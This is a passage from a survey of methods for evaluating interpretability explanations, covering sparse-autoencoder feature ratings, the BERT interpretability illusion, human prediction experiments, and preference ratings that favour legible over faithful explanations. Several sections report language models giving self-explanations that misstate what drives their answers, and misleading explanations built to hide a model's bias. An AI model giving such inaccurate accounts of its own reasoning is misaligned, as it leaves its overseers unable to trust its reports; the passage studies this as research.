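| If some of those don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from the effects on those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because a unit with full marks on the third line has no misfits to assess on the fourth.

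The choice of examples matters as much as the rubric, because top-activating examples can hide a unit's other meanings. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. If the maximum is 11, the rater sees some examples with activations between 0 and 1, some between 1 and 2, and so on. A plain random sample of active tokens would contain few strong activations, because weak ones are much more common.

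Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones. The gap between features and neurons is too large to attribute to slightly generous scoring. The absolute score of 12 is less reliable because it comes from one person who worked on the project, and nobody measured whether a second rater would agree.

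In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They then drew 30 features at random from each dictionary. Two authors examined each feature together, looking at its 20 top-activating examples, random examples from lower in its activation range, the tokens it promoted and the earlier tokens that had contributed to it. They accepted a feature only if they noticed a clear pattern, such as one that held in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones.

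In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues accepted between 60 percent of the features (layer 8) and 97 percent (layers 0, 2 and 4), averaging 80 percent over the 12 layers. In one layer of Google's larger Gemma-2B, they accepted 66 percent. These figures are rough because each layer's sample had only 30 features. They expected errors in both directions, since a rater may overlook a second meaning or fail to spot an abstract one.

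They also put the 30 sampled features from each layer of GPT-2 small online, so anyone can dispute a particular rating. An interim post from the same project, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), shows why this is useful. It describes striking families of features, such as those that predict the next number in a sequence. The team admitted that the post probably overrepresents these families, many of which were easier to spot because earlier research had led them to expect them. The post also links to the first 30 features of every layer, so readers can see how often the families appear among features that weren't chosen to illustrate them.

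### What happens to dead features

Kissane and colleagues drew their samples from live features only. They left out any feature that did not activate at least once in 100,000 inputs, so their percentages describe the live part of each dictionary. To get the share of the whole dictionary, one has to multiply:

$$\text{clear share of all features} = \text{clear share of live features} \times (1 - \text{share left out})$$

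This assumes that none of the omitted features is clear. If raters find 80 percent of live features clear, the result depends heavily on how many others there are:

| Share of features left out | Clear share of the whole dictionary |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 11% | 71% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |

Bricken and colleagues excluded about 11 percent of their 4,096 features. Of those excluded, 168 never fired in 100 million examples and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Even if every remaining feature were clear, clear features would make up about 89 percent of the whole dictionary.

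Larger exclusions also occur. Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model, in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own work. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. A study that left these features out could report that nearly all features were clear even though most of the dictionary was unclear.

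Leaving out dead features is reasonable if the question is which features a user of the dictionary will encounter, because a feature that never fires can't confuse anyone. But it is misleading when comparing methods that produce different numbers of dead features. Suppose two methods each produce a dictionary of 16,384 features. With the first, half the features are dead and 90 percent of the rest are clear, giving about 7,400 clear features. With the second, none are dead and 75 percent are clear, giving about 12,300. The first method has the higher percentage of clear features when dead ones are left out, even though it finds far fewer of them.

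Researchers also choose how to define a "dead" feature. A feature for a rare script might fire once in a million inputs, which would probably make it dead under Kissane and colleagues' rule but not under Bricken and colleagues' rule. A study should therefore report the size of the dictionary, the number of features excluded, the rule for excluding them, and the share of the remaining features that raters found clear.

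### One neuron, several corpora

Even a complete list of units can mislead if all the examples come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this while looking for meaningful neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They ran a collection of sentences through the model and read the ones that activated a neuron most.

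The top sentences for neuron 221 seem to have an obvious theme within each dataset, but the themes are unrelated. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Someone who saw only these would have called it a song-title neuron. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

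To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested randomly chosen neurons on four corpora: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the set was a neuron's top examples or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
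|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random sentences seldom showed any pattern, so the patterns in the top examples were mostly real properties of the sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four corpora, and random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

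This seems to contradict the AlexNet result, where random directions matched far fewer concepts than the original units did, but the two studies used different networks and different tests. Network Dissection requires a unit's strongest responses to overlap with one concept across a whole collection of images. The BERT annotators only had to see something in common among ten sentences, which is a much easier test to pass.

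Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one corpus to the next. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations alone. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences in a corpus that are furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme, even if the direction itself doesn't correspond to that theme. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, which is a reason to use more than one rater in studies like that of Bricken and colleagues.

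They also checked whether some directions keep the same meaning across corpora. They sorted each corpus into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, then tested whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single corpus, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance, but only 1.9 percent showed the pattern in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in four independent corpora, so some neurons track something general. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) overstates the result by taking the study to show that no concept from these datasets reflects what individual neurons encode.

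The illusion may be weaker for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single set of activations to represent a whole sentence, whereas SAE features usually activate on particular tokens, which narrows down the possible causes. Bricken and colleagues also used the Pile, a large and varied text collection, instead of a narrow corpus. But a feature's top 20 examples may still all come from the source that activates it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and a browser could help by showing each feature's top examples from several sources side by side.

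### Counting features or counting activation

The percentage of features that are clear counts every feature equally, although some are far more active than others. Suppose a dictionary has 100 live features. On a typical input, the 99 clear features together carry 70 percent of the activation, and the one unclear feature carries the other 30 percent. The clear share is 99 percent by count but 70 percent when weighted by activation. The weighted figure reflects that someone using the dictionary to explain what the model represents on that input will be unable to name 30 percent of it.

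Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a feature's share of the activation its dominance. On an input $x$ it is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and its average over many inputs, $\bar\rho_i$, measures how much the dictionary relies on the feature overall. If $c_i$ is 1 for a clear feature and 0 for an unclear one, then the weighted share is $\sum_i c_i \bar\rho_i$. In the example, this is 0.70.

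Activation is concentrated in practice, though seldom as much as in the example. Zhang and Wang examined dictionaries with thousands of features each. The ten features that fired most often in a dictionary accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of its activation, and for over 30 percent in some dictionaries.

Zhang and Wang ranked the features in each of more than 600 autoencoders by dominance, divided them into quarters and drew 20 features from each quarter. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, then used it to rank three new examples by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The order was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse than the rest in 65 percent of the autoencoders.

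The effect is statistically significant but small. If the four quarters count equally, average accuracy is about 63.5 percent. If the most dominant quarter accounted for all the activation, the weighted average would be 61.8 percent. So weighting by activation usually changes the overall result by less than two percentage points, unless a few top features are much worse than the rest of their quarter. The type of autoencoder matters more. In two widely used types, TopK and BatchTopK, the most dominant quarter was five to six points behind. In two others, Gated and JumpReLU, there was no significant difference. Zhang and Wang think the settings they used for those two types may explain this.

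The test also left out rare features. To have enough examples, Zhang and Wang required a feature to fire in at least 80 of the text passages they sampled, which is 5 percent of their typical sample of 1,600 short passages (50 batches of 32). They therefore compared very common features with fairly common ones.

In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter also had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Zhang and Wang called two features redundant if their dictionary directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In one dictionary, for example, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired on largely separate tokens, so their top examples would look like two distinct concepts. But adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the same next word, "aim", more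 likely. A rater would probably accept both features as clear, and a count of clear features would then include two concepts where the model may have only one.

A weighted share is not always the better figure. Activation is an imperfect proxy for influence, since a feature can be strongly active and barely affect the output. Weighting also means that rare features barely count towards the total, yet a feature that fires on one token in a million may matter most to someone looking for signs of a rare but dangerous behaviour. If researchers sample from every level of dominance, including the rare features, and report the clear share at each level, readers can apply their own weights.

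## Experiments in which people use an explanation to predict the model

When a rater calls a feature clear, the rating procedure cannot show that this opinion is wrong. Researchers can instead ask people questions whose right answers depend on the model, such as which of two new images activates a neuron more. If people do better with an explanation than without it, the explanation has given them useful information. It is harder to measure how much, because scores also depend on how difficult the questions are and how well people would do without the explanation.

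### Finding the intruder

An early test of this kind comes from research on topic models, statistical tools for finding themes in a collection of documents. A topic gives every word a probability, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually presented a topic by listing its most probable words and assumed readers would recognise a theme. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption by asking people to spot a word that didn't belong.

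They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Then they shuffled the six words. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, and they will be right one time in six. The score for topic $k$ is the share of people who find the intruder:

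$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the intruder, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that person $s$ chose, and $S$ is the number of people, which was eight for each topic. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most one in eight. Someone skimming the list might well have labeled it a politics topic without noticing that "taxis" didn't fit.

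Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but people did worst at finding the intruders in its topics. Researchers who chose models by statistical fit may therefore have been choosing less coherent topics. The test may explain part of this result, because the correlated model finds topics that tend to occur together, and an intruder from a related topic may be harder to spot. A low score can mean either that the topic is incoherent or that the intruder fits in well.

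The intruder test also uses only a topic's five most probable words, much as a figure shows only a neuron's top-activating examples. It measures how coherent those words are, which is closer to legibility than to faithfulness.

### Choosing between two images

Researchers can test explanations of units in an image classifier with a forced-choice task. The participant sees images meant to explain a unit, then must choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

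In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this design to test synthetic images optimised to excite a unit. They compared these with ordinary photographs that strongly excite the same unit. The units came from InceptionV1, and they measured a unit's activation on an image as its average over all positions.

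In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images, 92 percent with photographs, and close to 50 percent with no explanatory images. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the synthetic images did.

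These percentages look better than they are because they include lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess blindly among $m$ options, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know the answer in a share $k$ of cases:

$$k = \frac{ma - 1}{m - 1}$$

With two options, 92 percent accuracy corresponds to knowing the answer 84 percent of the time and guessing at random otherwise, and 82 percent accuracy corresponds to knowing it 64 percent of the time.

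In a second experiment, 23 people again scored higher with photographs, at 91 percent compared with 72 percent. The scores fell to 73 and 64 percent when people saw a single strongly activating image instead of nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. People who knew about image classifiers did no better than people who didn't.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether units that researchers had picked for display were easier for participants than randomly chosen ones. They were slightly easier, but not significantly so. This is mildly reassuring about published figures, though an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference. The test was also easy, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to find the best performance people could reach and so took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. They were often surprised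 when participants found the right image but couldn't say how, so a participant can evidently choose correctly without an interpretation of the unit that anyone could write down.

### Covering part of an image

Dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do.

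The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed five groups of 50, each of which saw a different kind of explanatory image. Two of the researchers also took the test under all five conditions.

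| Explanatory images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People with no explanation (bottom row) were already 10 percentage points above chance. They could use what they knew about photographs and classifiers. For example, someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would be right 63 percent of the time. Synthetic images raised accuracy to 17 points above chance, so they added about seven points. This was no more than photographs added, even though synthetic images were supposed to be good at isolating causes.

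The patches were all the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. People tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit. A sharper intervention might therefore have shown a larger benefit, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that it would favour synthetic images.

### Nine models and harder questions

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, since a network with more neurons has less need to pack several features into each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea on nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets contained from about one million to 400 million images. The team drew 84 units at random from each model and tested each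 one with 30 people. More than 1,900 people took part in total.

With photographs as explanations, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Differences between the models were small, and people did slightly worse with the newest designs than with InceptionV1, the oldest. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model. All nine models are small by current standards, so the experiment shows only that people did no better with larger models within this range.

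In the original test, the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. The more important finding is that accuracy fell sharply when the team made the questions harder for two of the models by using images from around the 99th percentile of activation instead. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic images, a modest increase in difficulty brought people close to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the original test were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

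Extreme images inflate accuracy because participants can choose correctly even when they misunderstand the unit. Suppose a unit responds to dog faces, and a participant thinks it responds to animals. The participant will correctly choose a dog over an empty beach, but the mistaken interpretation won't help them choose between a dog and a cat. An 80 percent score on a test with extreme images therefore shows only that people can tell a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest, not that they understand how it behaves on ordinary images.

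These experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The expense is one reason some researchers now ask language models, instead of people, to predict activations.

### Predicting a model's output

The same approach works for explanations of a whole model's decisions. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. In a forward simulation test, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output on others. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output on a changed version of that input.

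Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that such tests are easy to get wrong. An explanation can give the answer away, as when the attribution tool LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so they tested people on inputs that hadn't been explained. They also measured people's accuracy before showing them any explanations, and made them answer every question so that a method couldn't look good by covering only a few cases. They balanced the data so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, because otherwise people could predict an accurate model's outputs well just by giving the true answers.

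Thirty-two students gave 2,166 responses about two models. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives each word or attribute a weight.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction should stay the same.
- Prototype shows a similar known case.
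- Decision boundary shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. It groups the same responses twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| | Text | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
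| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 comparisons. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could have missed real benefits. The results do make it unlikely that any of these methods gives a large improvement in general. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate how accurately they would predict the model.

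In one failure, the model had rated a "bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so people couldn't use it to predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

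### What people learn from attribution maps

Many attribution tools for images produce a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two such methods, GradCAM and BagNet, along with two models that explain their predictions by matching parts of an image to parts of training images. A total of 950 people took part in its 19 studies.

In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four possible predictions, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge of birds. Chance was 25 percent. When the model's prediction was right, people scored 71 percent with GradCAM, 46 percent with BagNet, 55 percent with ProtoPNet and 34 percent with ProtoTree. After correcting for guessing, 71 percent with four options is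 equivalent to about 81 percent with two. When the model was wrong, the score with GradCAM fell to 26 percent.

That drop could occur even if GradCAM represented the model accurately, because the task asked which prediction was correct, and a faithful explanation of a mistaken model may well point to the wrong bird. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked which class the model had predicted. GradCAM users answered correctly 69 percent of the time when the model was right and 54 percent when it was wrong. BagNet users were correct 50 and 30 percent of the time, even though BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so they only had to pick the reddest of four pictures.

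The results for the other two models are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues simplified their explanations. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions in a row, for instance, but participants made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants also didn't see the activation values that such models use to reach a decision. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well people would cope with the full explanations.

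Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also considered the simplification unfair, since complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. In their own experiment, with 1,150 people, participants learned from explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new images without any explanation. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. This avoids a weakness of testing the same people before and after, where some of the improvement may come from practice. Colin and colleagues measured the usefulness of an explanation as a ratio of accuracies after $K$ training examples:

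$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

One group saw heatmaps of the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye, computed without using the model. This controls for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention. The table gives accuracy averaged over three rounds of testing, where chance is 50 percent.

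| Task | No explanation | Heatmap unrelated to the model | Best of six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% (GradCAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% (Saliency) |

In the first task, the model relied on the background, such as snow, and a heatmap could easily show this. In the third, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, it can show that the ears matter, but not which ear shape leads the model to classify an animal as a red fox. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation, but it remains tentative because there were only three tasks.

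They also compared usefulness with a common faithfulness metric, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the model's score drops. Methods that did well on the metric were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. Either the metric is poor or some faithful heatmaps are too hard to read, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Success on the husky task also doesn't prove that participants found the cause of the model's decisions. If the snowy wolf photographs were also brighter than the husky ones, "bright means wolf" would predict the model's answers as well as "snow means wolf". The translation neuron that might detect either doctors or men poses the same problem.

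### When a language model explains itself

Researchers have started to use counterfactual simulation to test language models' verbal explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using five other language models instead of people as observers.

The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and each had two possible answers. A model might judge from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease, and explain why. An observer then saw a second real patient whose profile differed in at most two attributes, and predicted the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The team used 7,000 such pairs. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that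 the explanation achieved:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, the gain is 8/30, or about 27 percent. A negative value means the explanation misled the observers.

All 18 models' explanations helped observers predict the model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. The gains varied widely by subject, from 43 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved into the men when the team swapped the sexes.

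Some of the shortfall arises because models answer inconsistently, which makes perfect prediction impossible. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach a gain of 78 percent, compared with the 36 percent its explanations achieved.

An explanation can improve predictions by describing the model's reasoning, or merely by offering sensible reasons for the answer. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction was larger with the models' own explanations in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with its own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. This small advantage is evidence that models have some knowledge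 of themselves that other models lack. But explanations written without access to the model's internal workings provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain can't be credited to a description of those workings.

People may also benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is about seven more correct answers per 350 questions, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models that took the same kind of test improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent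 of the time, so it is doubtful that language models can substitute for people in this kind of experiment.

The type of follow-up question also affected how much the explanations helped. When language models wrote the follow-up questions, the explanations gave people almost no help. The explanations helped most, by six points, when the follow-up added background facts to the original question. Some explanations distracted people. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed the model would call police work dangerous and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

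Mayne and colleagues worked mainly with short records and two possible answers, in settings with no obvious incentive for concealment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where the models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five observer models. Training the models to explain themselves produced confident, specific statements about what would have changed their behaviour, but many were wrong. These statements helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate.

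## When preference ratings favour legible explanations over faithful ones

Researchers can score people's predictions of a model's output against the actual output. Many studies instead record which explanation people prefer, how much they trust it or how clear they find it. These ratings are easy to collect and are a reasonable measure of legibility. But they reflect faithfulness only as far as the raters can check an explanation against the model, and most raters can't check it at all.

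### An invented example

Suppose explanation A is a neat sentence that gets the model mostly wrong. On scales from 0 to 1, its legibility is 0.9 and its faithfulness is 0.3. Explanation B is harder to read but more accurate, with a legibility of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0.8. Suppose also that people's ratings follow a simple rule:

$$R = L + vF$$

Suppose a rater scores each explanation as $L + vF$, where $L$ is legibility, $F$ is faithfulness, and $v$ is how far the rater can check the explanation against the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Explanation A, with $L = 0.9$ and $F = 0.3$, scores $0.9 + 0.3v$. Explanation B, with $L = 0.5$ and $F = 0.8$, scores $0.5 + 0.8v$. The rater therefore prefers A, the less faithful explanation, whenever $v$ is below 0.8.

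| How far the rater can check ($v$) | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Real ratings won't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that A can win even when the raters are careful. These raters would weight both qualities equally if they could see both. Recruiting more of them would make the average ratings more precise, but A would still be rated higher.

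### What tilts the ratings

Raters often see nothing of the model's behaviour. Someone given only an image, an explanation and a rating scale has nothing to check the explanation against, so $v$ is close to 0. Expertise in the subject helps less than one might expect, because it lets raters judge whether an explanation is medically sound, for example, but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that would convince a layperson, and they want studies to take account of raters' expertise. But if a model based its diagnosis on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, and the explanation cited the right symptoms, the doctor would probably approve of the explanation.

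Raters also tend to favour explanations that match their intuition, as some of the people Krishna and colleagues questioned said they did. If this adds 0.2 to A's rating, A is rated above B for every value of $v$, so even a rater who could check both explanations completely would prefer A.

Researchers sometimes drop unclear explanations before collecting ratings, so the average rating covers only the explanations they kept. Dropping them can also hide what the model does, because if a model relies on something hard to name, the explanations that mention it are likely to be unclear.

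Evaluations also often lack a control explanation that is clearly written but false. If an explanation scores 8 out of 10 for clarity and a false one in the same style also scores 8, the score isn't evidence of faithfulness.

The bias grows when developers tune a method on ratings. In the example, a change that adds $a$ to legibility and takes $b$ from faithfulness raises the rating whenever $a > vb$. At $v = 0.2$, a change that lowers faithfulness by 0.4 still raises the rating if it increases legibility by more than 0.08. Explanations written by language models have this problem from the start. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise these models to produce coherent and helpful responses, and that the models tend to agree with their users.

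### Ratings compared with performance

In their experiment on predicting a model's outputs, Hase and Bansal also had the students rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told the students to judge the reasons and ignore whether the model's output was right. In the counterfactual test, each student both rated an explanation and predicted the output on the changed input. If ratings are a good guide to usefulness, higher ratings should go with more correct predictions.

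Hase and Bansal found no sign of a link between ratings and accuracy. For film reviews (640 responses), moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For census records (515 responses), the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, but they also include gains of about five points for each step on the rating scale, which would be a strong relationship. A larger study might find a link.

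The students were better informed than most raters because they had already seen the model's outputs on the original inputs. But they didn't yet know how the model treated the changed inputs, which they needed to know to catch a misleading explanation.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a clearer conflict between preference and performance. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the session, it explained its advice by showing four photographs of meals it had classed as similar, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

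Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists and 65 percent trusted them more. The table shows how often the same people gave the right answer.

| | With similar photographs | With ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| AI's advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the difference in the bottom row is statistically significant. So most people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical setup and got the same main results. They invented the AI's outputs, so the explanations had no real computation to be faithful to. The experiment shows that preference can be a poor guide to usefulness, but it didn't test whether preference is a good guide to faithfulness.

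Buçinca and colleagues also had 183 other people predict the AI's decisions instead of making their own. In this group the preference reversed, and 62 percent favoured the photographs. They think this is because predicting the AI requires studying its explanations, which people making their own decisions can skim. People predicted the AI correctly 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. So a simulation test, even though its answers can be scored as right or wrong, would not have shown the difference that appeared when people used the AI's advice.

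### False explanations that people accept

Data scientists know how models go wrong, so they should be harder to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a census dataset, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and a tool for explaining it. Some used SHAP, which computes Shapley values. The others used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can see how it works by plotting the curves. Kaur and colleagues had added typical problems to the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

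The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and 4 of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names swapped so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The two groups did not differ detectably in how reasonable they found the explanations, but those who saw the altered charts had less confidence in the model. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model, although only the explanation had changed. The survey gave them no way to query the model to check whether it or the explanation was at fault.

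The false charts made people too suspicious of the model, but had no detectable effect on how ready they thought it was to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

A false explanation is more dangerous when it makes a bad model look good. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) constructed misleading explanations and tested them on domain experts. According to Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias.

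Lakkaraju and Bastani warn that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still conceal its biases. Suppose a model uses applicants' race to decide on loans, and race correlates strongly with postcode. A rule that mentions only postcodes could reproduce most of the model's decisions. People who learned the rule would do well on most tests of predicting those decisions, but they would trust a model they ought to reject.

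### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

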